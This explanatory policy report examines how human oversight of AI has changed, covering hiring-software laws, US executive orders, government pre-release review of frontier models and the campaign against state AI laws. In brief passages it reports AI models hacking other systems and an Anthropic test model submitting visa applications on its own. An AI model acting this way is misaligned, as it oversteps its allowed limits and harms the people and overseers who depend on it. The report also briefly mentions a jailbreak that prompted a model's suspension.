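# The Erosion of Human Oversight of AI: The Evidence and the Effect on Public Trust

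## What oversight of AI is and why trust might depend on it

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people outside an AI system to learn what it does, judge it, and correct or stop it. Legislators, regulators, auditors, company safety staff and ordinary employees all exercise some oversight. Many critics argue that governments, companies and users are giving up this ability under pressure to cut regulation, while the technology grows more powerful. They argue that public trust in AI will suffer as a result.

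The argument makes two claims: that oversight of AI is shrinking, and that public trust depends on oversight. Laws, their start dates, audit rights and company policies can settle the first. The second requires evidence about people, and researchers disagree about it. Trust could rise even after a government repealed all its AI rules if the products worked well, and strict rules might not affect trust if nobody noticed them.

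### Four kinds of oversight in one hiring tool

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a job and leases software that scores each CV. Recruiters read only the top hundred. An applicant with a low score may never learn that the software exists, so any mistake the software makes has to be found some other way.

One form of oversight is legal, which legislatures, regulators and courts exercise through binding rules. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. The law prohibits employers from using automated employment decision tools without a bias audit and the required notices to candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker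 Protection, which enforces the law.

The audit is an independent evaluation, meaning testing by a body that the developer does not control. The New York law bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the company or the outcome. The audit's main calculation is an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination and warrants a closer look.

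The company that built the software has its own safeguards. It can test the model before release, keep records of the training data, and withhold scores for CVs in a format that the model reads badly. The company has the most direct access to the technology, but outsiders usually have to rely on its own account of these checks.

Finally, in human review, a person checks individual outputs and has the power to change them. For example, a recruiter might open a low-scored CV and invite the applicant anyway. The check is weaker if the recruiter could do this but never does, which is a common worry because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking).

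A claim of human oversight can also exempt an employer from independent evaluation, even though nobody outside the company checks the claim. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgment. An employer that reports giving its recruiters' judgment more weight therefore does not need an audit. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers can run identical software and have different legal duties. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's view of whether it is covered.

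### Five questions to ask of any rule

A statute's existence settles very little, then. Five questions get closer to whether oversight has grown or shrunk in a given case:

1. Who is covered?
2. What can the overseer learn?
3. How independent is the overseer?
4. What can it stop?
5. Is the rule in force?

Erosion means a lasting loss of the overseer's information, independence or power to intervene. A change of method is not erosion if the overseer still knows as much and can do as much. Strictly speaking, a hoped-for improvement in oversight that does not happen is not erosion either.

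New York's law does better on some of these questions than on others, and coverage is its weakest point. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The study does not treat these low numbers as proof of mass law-breaking, because they have several possible explanations. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, may have notified applicants by email, or may have commissioned an audit and withheld it. Because outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, researchers can count the employers who comply but not those who break the law, a condition the study calls "null compliance."

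The overseer also has limited information. Each employer posts its own report, and the city keeps no central register. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's system and training data. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every bias audit they could find as of early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They noted that even some auditors have argued that the audits are not holistic evaluations of the tools.

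The rule about financial stakes helps keep auditors independent, although the employer still chooses and hires them. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for using an unaudited tool, but the law sets no limit on how biased an audited tool may be. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. Other discrimination law would still apply, which gives employers a reason to publish only good results. A year of daily fines at the top rate comes to $547,500, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair or that employers with worse numbers kept them private.

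### Repealed, delayed and unenforced rules

The fifth question, whether the rule is in force, has more than two answers. Hiring software supplies a case of each.

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was one of the first broad state laws on AI. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, legislators moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026, opponents challenged it in federal court, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending. The governor signed that replacement on May 14, 2026, and the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the repeal removed a duty to conduct impact assessments, and connects the change to wider concern about overregulation in Washington and Brussels. Without that duty, there will be no required assessments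 for anyone to request later.

Colorado still has a rule, however. The official summary of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists duties that begin on January 1, 2027. Developers must give employers documentation of a tool's intended uses, training data categories and known limitations. If the tool helped to reject an applicant, the applicant must receive a plain-language account of its role within 30 days and can ask for meaningful human review. The attorney general enforces these duties, but until 2030 a company gets 60 days' notice to fix any violation that can be fixed. The state therefore gave up some documentation that companies would have produced in advance and chose to rely on explanation and review after a rejection. Whether this erodes oversight or only changes its method depends on how many rejected applicants use their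 rights, which nobody can know yet.

The European Union has delayed its requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the 2024 law of that name, defines these as uses that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and includes CV-sorting software among them. The requirements were due on August 2, 2026, but *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the Council of the EU, gives the new date for stand-alone systems as December 2, 2027. The requirements remain in the law, and companies can prepare for them. However, people who apply for jobs during the sixteen-month delay lose the protection for good, and a postponement can be the first step toward repeal, as it was in Colorado.

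New York City left Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, in place but barely enforced it. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. Enforcement depended on complaints, yet 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. City officials had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Oversight lost through weak enforcement is the hardest kind of loss to see, because anyone counting statutes will count Local Law 144 as a success. It is also the easiest to reverse, since the agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and can carry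 them out without new legislation.

The choice of baseline year matters as much as the kind of loss. Oversight of hiring software has grown since 2020, when no law required a bias audit of a commercial tool. Measured from the summer of 2024, it seems to have collapsed, because Colorado and the EU had both enacted broad laws that were due to be running by August 2026, and in December 2026 neither set of hiring rules is in effect. Yet slightly more law is in effect now than in 2024, since New York's rule still applies and the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces took effect in February 2025. Critics who speak of erosion often have the 2024 baseline in mind, and part of what they are measuring is a broken promise. That is a real grievance, and people may have planned around the promise, but it differs from losing a protection that once worked.

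Rules can cover less over time even if they don't change. If employers use software for more of their hiring while the definition of a covered tool stays the same, the share of decisions that anyone outside the company examines will fall.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on a system or institution while exposed to harm if it fails. Trustworthiness is how much the system or institution deserves that reliance. The two are often confused. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, describes two uses of "trustworthiness" in the wider literature, one for an objective attribute of the trusted party and one for how the truster perceives it. Only the first use allows for people being wrong about whether something is trustworthy.

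People can trust an AI system too much or too little. An applicant may trust a scoring tool that discriminates against her, or refuse to apply through one that would have treated her better than a tired recruiter. More trust is therefore not good in itself. If oversight falls and trust stays high, the public may be more exposed to harm than it realizes.

Legislators tend to treat trustworthiness and trust as the same thing. The European Commission says the AI Act aims to foster trustworthy AI, and then writes that the act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". A law can make a tool more deserving of trust, but people may not trust it more as a result. *Regulating for Trust*, a legal analysis of this gap, concludes that rules about which tasks AI may perform are among the measures more likely to influence trust, while efforts to make people aware of their own complacency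 around machines have a more limited effect.

What people are asked to trust also matters. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, draws on earlier work that separates trust in the technology from trust in the institutions behind it. In that work, trust in the technology is based mainly on its usefulness and effectiveness, while trust in the institutions is based on their perceived intentions and values. A job applicant can believe that hiring software scores CVs accurately and still doubt the employer's reasons for using it.

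### Where trust comes from: two accounts

*The Sanction of Authority* (2021), by Lancaster University computer scientist Bran Knowles and IBM researcher John Richards, makes the fullest case that trust depends on oversight. It starts from the position of people like the job applicant, who are subject to AI without being its users. Most research on trust in AI imagines a user who examines a particular system, forms a belief about its ability and intentions, decides to accept the risk, and acts. Members of the public cannot do any of this. They lack the expertise to judge one system, let alone the hundreds they meet, they often do not know that they are dealing with AI, and they have no real option to refuse. Their distrust therefore does not put market pressure on companies, because they have no purchase to withhold.

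People rely on many things they cannot inspect, such as medicines and banks. Drawing on sociology, chiefly the work of Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards explain that people trust the system to have working mechanisms for keeping its members honest. For AI, the relevant "institution" is the system of rules and enforcement that companies operate under, not the companies themselves. It needs norms with visible penalties for breaking them, because norms lose their legitimacy when rule-breakers go unpunished. It also needs somebody with the power to act against offenders, who must be subject to checks as well, and signs that people can recognize, as a white coat identifies a doctor.

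Knowles and Richards conclude that the public does not need to know how an AI system works, only that suitably skilled people can examine it and have the authority to enforce their decisions. Companies' ethics review boards and technical documentation give outside auditors useful material, but Knowles and Richards consider them insufficient assurance because they remain internal to the organization. When officials and companies find and withdraw a harmful system, they should announce it to show that the controls work. Explaining a system's inner workings to the public may even do damage by suggesting that the public is responsible for checking it. Lastly, they argue that pursuing trust has a useful side effect, since "seeking to earn trust forces one to become more trustworthy".

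History partly supports the argument in *The Sanction of Authority*. Middleton, Letouzé and colleagues (2022), in *Trust, Regulation and Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence within the European Region*, observe that since the Industrial Revolution trust has ultimately rested on regulatory systems set up by governments and standards bodies. But *The Sanction of Authority* is theoretical, with no survey or experiment, and it predates ChatGPT. Its premise that hardly anyone consciously adopts AI still describes job applicants well, but not people who choose to use a chatbot every day and can judge its answers for themselves.

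The rival view that trust comes mainly from using AI fits that person better. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people with more exposure to AI and familiarity with it consistently trust it more, with examples from the United States and India. It also cites work from the United Arab Emirates in which explainability predicted trust among both students and the general public, which conflicts with the claim that explanations are useless or worse. On this view, people learn to trust AI much as they learn to trust a car, by using it, and the law has little to do with that experience.

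The evidence for this view is mostly correlational, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already trust AI are more likely to try it. The same review finds that trust in institutions also matters. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) complicates both accounts, reporting that more knowledge of AI does not by itself raise trust and that Danes have only moderate and conditional trust in AI despite their high trust in public institutions. This weakens Knowles and Richards's theory less than it seems to, because the theory concerns confidence in the control of AI specifically, and a large international survey that the paper discusses found that confidence in AI's developers and in the adequacy of its regulation was the strongest driver of trust. The finding that the public remains skeptical of government regulators is a bigger problem for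 the theory, because an auditor's approval reassures only people who believe the auditor.

The two accounts imply different effects on trust if oversight falls. On the institutional view, trust should fall too if people notice, and it should fall most where they have no choice about the system, as in hiring or public benefits. Visible failures to punish should reduce trust more than little-noticed changes to a statute, and a well-publicized enforcement action should raise it even if the technology stays the same. On the experience view, trust should depend on use and performance. Deregulation would not change trust, or would even raise it if lighter rules gave people more good products, until products began to fail in ways that users could see.

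Both accounts predict that trust will drop after a notorious accident, so such a drop cannot show which account is right. Better evidence would come from a case where the rules changed but the product did not, or where two groups lived under the same rules but only one used the technology.

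## US federal policy: from repealed rules to unpublished reviews

Congress has never passed a general law on AI. Presidents have instead set policy through executive orders, which instruct federal agencies and can be cancelled by the next president in a day. Federal policy has therefore changed more than the hiring laws did. Between 2023 and 2026, the government went from requiring reports on the largest AI models, to requiring almost nothing of their developers, to deciding in private when a company could release a model.

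### What Order 14110 required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it assigned work to agencies, such as writing guidelines for testing AI models. Its main requirement for companies was in section 4.2, which directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term roughly means a general-purpose model powerful enough to threaten national security if misused.

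Each company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), and explain how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government wrote testing guidance, those results had to cover help with biological weapons, discovery of software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

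The order set provisional reporting thresholds based on computing power. They covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about 11.6 days to train a model at the main threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so the government could expect to know about the hardware some weeks before anyone finished training a reportable model on it. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their machines for large training runs.

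None of this gave officials a new power to stop a release. A company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day without breaching section 4.2. Companies sent the reports to the government, not the public.

By July 2024, agencies had reported completing every action the order required within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The legal basis for the order's reporting requirement was less secure. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued that earlier presidents had used the act for physical supply and production crises, and that Biden lacked the authority to regulate AI with it.

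President Donald Trump made that argument moot by revoking the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, and nothing replaced it. That counts as erosion because the government lost its right to the information. The loss was partial because Anthropic and OpenAI had separate agreements to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for a public account of the tests.

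### The case for lighter rules

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order, suspend or rewrite whatever conflicted with the new policy, and produce an action plan within 180 days.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." In June the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dropping "safety" from the name did not by itself change what the institute could learn or test, so it is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of eroded oversight.

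The AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. In its introduction, as reproduced by Chiang, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote that "the AI race is America's to win". They mainly had China in mind as the rival, and the plan proposed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) lists faster innovation and more American AI infrastructure among the plan's pillars.

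The race argument has some force. A rule that delays American companies by six months but does not bind Chinese ones shortens any American lead by six months. But the argument applies less to Biden's order than its advocates implied, because the order required paperwork and no waiting period. It is a much stronger objection to a system in which companies need permission to release a model, and the same administration later built something close to that.

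The cultural objection was to "woke AI". Order 14179 called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". On the day of the Action Plan, Trump signed a further order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Supporters see this as stopping developers from building political views into a product that millions of people consult. The order also places a government condition on model output, though only for models the government buys. Order 14365, on state AI laws, includes a similar concern about laws that make models alter "their truthful outputs" (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025).

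### The June 2026 order

The administration began to reconsider its approach after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model could find security flaws in software well enough to alarm officials responsible for banks and utilities. Some officials began to talk publicly about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before sale, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under a draft order in May, the government would get up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it more widely.

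Trump called off the signing planned for May 21. He disliked "certain aspects" of the text, and reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026), the worry was about dulling America's technological edge. Sacks dropped his opposition after officials cut the 90 days to 30, and Trump signed the order on June 2.

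Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

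| | Order 14110 (2023) | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under it | A published amount of computing power | A classified test of cyber ability |
| Company's participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Plans, security measures and the company's own test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Risks it names | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
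| New power to stop a release | None | None |

Access to a model is more useful than a company's report on it, because officials can run tests that the company did not think of or did not want to run. The 2026 order goes further than Biden's in this respect but is weaker in most others. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the classified criteria prove narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as whether a model's behavior fits human values, toward protection from threats such as cyberattacks.

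Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* shows that the order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order never defines "trusted partners" and sets no date by which anyone else must get the model. A developer and the government could therefore agree to limit a model to a small group indefinitely.

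Lawyers and officials disagreed over how to describe the arrangement. Ropes & Gray called it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026), and Skadden wrote that it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

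### Two companies held back

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access "by any foreign national" to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The suspension applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a statement quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

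Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the officials feared it would give unapproved people access to Fable's hacking abilities. One official told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security apparatus was better protected. Transformer infers that officials also wanted to block Fable for Americans, and chose export controls knowing that a total shutdown was the only way to comply.

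The department made its decision without the classified tests. Agencies had until August 1 to design them, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the department acted before the process could have begun. So officials removed a product from the market based on another company's report, with no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Public access returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

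In the first case, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models, so outsiders could not tell whether officials feared the model or disliked the company. Some evidence came on June 26, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned a general launch and wrote, "Bad news." Lee (2026) concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the government's treatment of Anthropic was part of a new policy for the whole industry.

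The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release on July 8. OpenAI's model had spent 12 days in restricted release, while Anthropic's had been unavailable for 19. The delays were similar even though OpenAI was on good terms with the White House and Anthropic was on bad terms, which counts against the idea that the policy was only a vendetta. Their treatment still differed, since OpenAI received a request before its launch and kept some customers, while Anthropic refused a request and then received an order that shut off a product already in use.

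In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. Officials were still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Developers may know more than the public, since the order directed agencies to design the framework with them. Customers, smaller competitors and members of Congress cannot look up what a company must do to get a model cleared.

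### The accord and its auditors

President Trump's public statements on AI changed about as much as federal policy did. On September 14, 2026, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to an Associated Press report that month. On September 29, he hosted technology executives at the White House and signed an AI safety accord with them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for companies to have "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to review what internal and external auditors find. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists the signers as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Trump called the document "morally binding". According to its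 text, laws might follow "over time".

The companies had largely written their own terms. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects press accounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. The one-page accord sets no penalties and originally set no dates. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed to it. The Associated Press noted that signers were already doing some of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after recent disclosures that AI models had hacked other systems.

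On October 4, Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). In Curi's view, its first job was to reconcile a divided Cabinet (*Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026). Its first "action" came after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to Gold (*Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

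On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which AI companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If the system works, it will partly replace the reporting that the government gave up in January 2025, though it will cover incidents instead of training runs. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

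The accord gained deadlines on December 3, after a meeting between the task force and the six companies. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. It will also "aim to have" an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, in White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out.

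Biden's order never required independent evaluation, so an outside audit of every leading developer would be a gain, though much depends on whether the findings are published. Like the accord, New York's hiring law lets companies pick their own auditors, but it requires them to post the results. The accord's signers have agreed to announce a timetable for their controls, but none of the commitments the White House listed in December requires them to publish an auditor's findings. If an auditor found serious failures at one of the six companies and reported them only to its board, the company could still meet every commitment on the list.

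Trump's later remarks broadly fit this arrangement, though they are in tension with each other. In early November, Reuters reported, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Trump has changed position on whether AI is dangerous, but he has consistently preferred measures that companies accept or the White House controls over rules that a legislature writes.

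### Has oversight returned?

Order 14110 let officials read about a dangerous model. In 2026 they went further, taking one off the market through a June 12 letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and then persuading a second company to hold its model back. The administration presents this as ordinary security work. Its spokesperson Liz Huston told Axios that the president's team was working closely together to strengthen cyber and national security (*Trump's shadow AI policy*, 2026). A senior official said of Lutnick, "He's fixing a problem."

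The government could keep the contents of its tests secret and still say which official makes the decision, how long a review may last, and how a company can appeal. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a published list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would be useful to hackers, and for some discretion, because formal rulemaking takes longer than the few months between new models.

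Critics from different political camps have focused on those omissions. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that its willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use" showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own AI export program. A foreign bank or hospital has less reason to build on an American model if the US government can abruptly cut off access. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-friendly think tank, calls the June order a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, not even the administration.

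The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees with this diagnosis but is more suspicious of the president's motives. It argues that without public rules, a president could secretly name one political party's committee a "trusted partner" and refuse the other party's, or delay one company's model while approving that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and the center has no evidence that either has happened. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the use of power without statutory authority, disclosure or a clear route to court.

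The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the government can still carry out the new AI testing process. The administration had cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three bodies responsible for the process, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The White House proposed cutting another $700 million from the agency's budget. The Brennan Center also considers the Treasury, which the order gave a leading role, short of the necessary expertise. Personal influence has partly taken the place of institutional capacity. Axios found that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took Amazon's call about Anthropic although he does not directly oversee AI testing, and that he and the national cyber director disagreed about who should lead the response.

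Just Security argues that leading developers can gain more from influencing officials than from a comprehensive law, because rules made with their input, by officials they can contact directly, tend to keep smaller rivals out. One objection is that OpenAI planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations. Just Security replies that a mandatory system designed around the leading developers would also protect them.

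Both readings are partly right, because the federal government has more power over AI companies than it had in 2024 but is less accountable for how it oversees them. It probably knows more about cyberattacks, though it has lost the right to see every large developer's test results on biological weapons and self-replication. The people who oversee the government have lost more. The reports companies filed under Biden's rule were also secret, but the rule itself was public, including the number of computing operations that triggered reporting. A company could therefore work out whether it was covered, and the Mercatus Center could argue that the rule was unlawful. Nobody outside the government can do the same with an unpublished framework.

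Under Knowles and Richards's institutional account of trust, this difference matters because the public relies on enforcers that it can see at work and that face checks themselves. The withdrawal of Fable was highly visible, but it followed no published criteria and targeted a company that the administration was already fighting. A skeptical observer could therefore read it as proof of either vigilance or favoritism.

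Congress could supply the missing checks. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, review by a judge and a possible override by Congress. The Brennan Center proposes an independent testing authority with its own funding. Members have introduced bills on frontier models, but in June Axios described Congress as frozen on AI ahead of the midterm elections. The executive branch has kept making policy without Congress.

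## The campaign to override state AI laws

Most binding AI rules in the United States come from the states. Congress left AI regulation largely to state legislators, who have passed laws on hiring software, chatbots, faked images and, since 2025, the largest AI models. Unlike Biden's executive order on AI, these laws also survive a change of president. Companies that dislike them and a White House that wants one national policy have therefore turned to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

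The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute overrides a state rule if Congress expressly says it does, or if nobody can obey both. Congress often overrides state rules when it sets a federal standard, as it did for car safety. The first attempt to override state AI laws would have removed them without replacing them.

### A ban, then an order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but its clauses have to concern money, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband funding. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their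 voices, negotiated a five-year version with more exemptions and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause.

The margin understates support for the ban, because even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. It directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they burden interstate commerce. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous and deny those states part of their broadband grants, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider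 similar conditions on their own grants. The order also called for a bill that would preempt state AI laws but spare some of them, including those on child safety.

Both methods are weaker than a statute. The government can win a lawsuit only if the state has broken an existing law, and it can attach a condition to a grant only if Congress has given it the discretion to do so. The threat may still deter a legislature that cannot tell in advance whether a bill will cost the state money.

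A case in Minnesota tested whether a state AI law could be blocked in court. The state banned AI "nudification", the generation of realistic intimate images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months after it passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed in September. Because the judge's decision was based mostly on timing, it is weak evidence of how a prompter lawsuit would fare.

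### Colorado's two laws

Order 14365 singled out one state law as an example, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and claimed that the act's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says that developers of high-risk systems, and the companies that used them, had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination in important decisions such as hiring.

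Colorado's AI law was in trouble within the state long before the federal government took an interest in it. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Legislators could not agree on changes and postponed the law instead. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Polis signed the replacement law 17 days later.

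The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal, but the idea probably did not come from the White House. Polis had asked for changes 19 months before Order 14365, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad bipartisan support for the new bill. In July, a federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the 2024 act, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, although Colorado had repealed it two months earlier.

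The table sets the duties in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) against those in its replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| | 2024 law (never in effect) | 2026 law (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and the companies using their tools | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
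| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
| Review for discrimination | Every year | None |
| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person, with a description of the system | A prominent public posting is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Main reasons, the system's contribution, type and source of data; no fixed deadline | The system's role, within 30 days; types and sources of data on request |
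| Wrong personal data | Opportunity to correct it | Instructions for correcting it |
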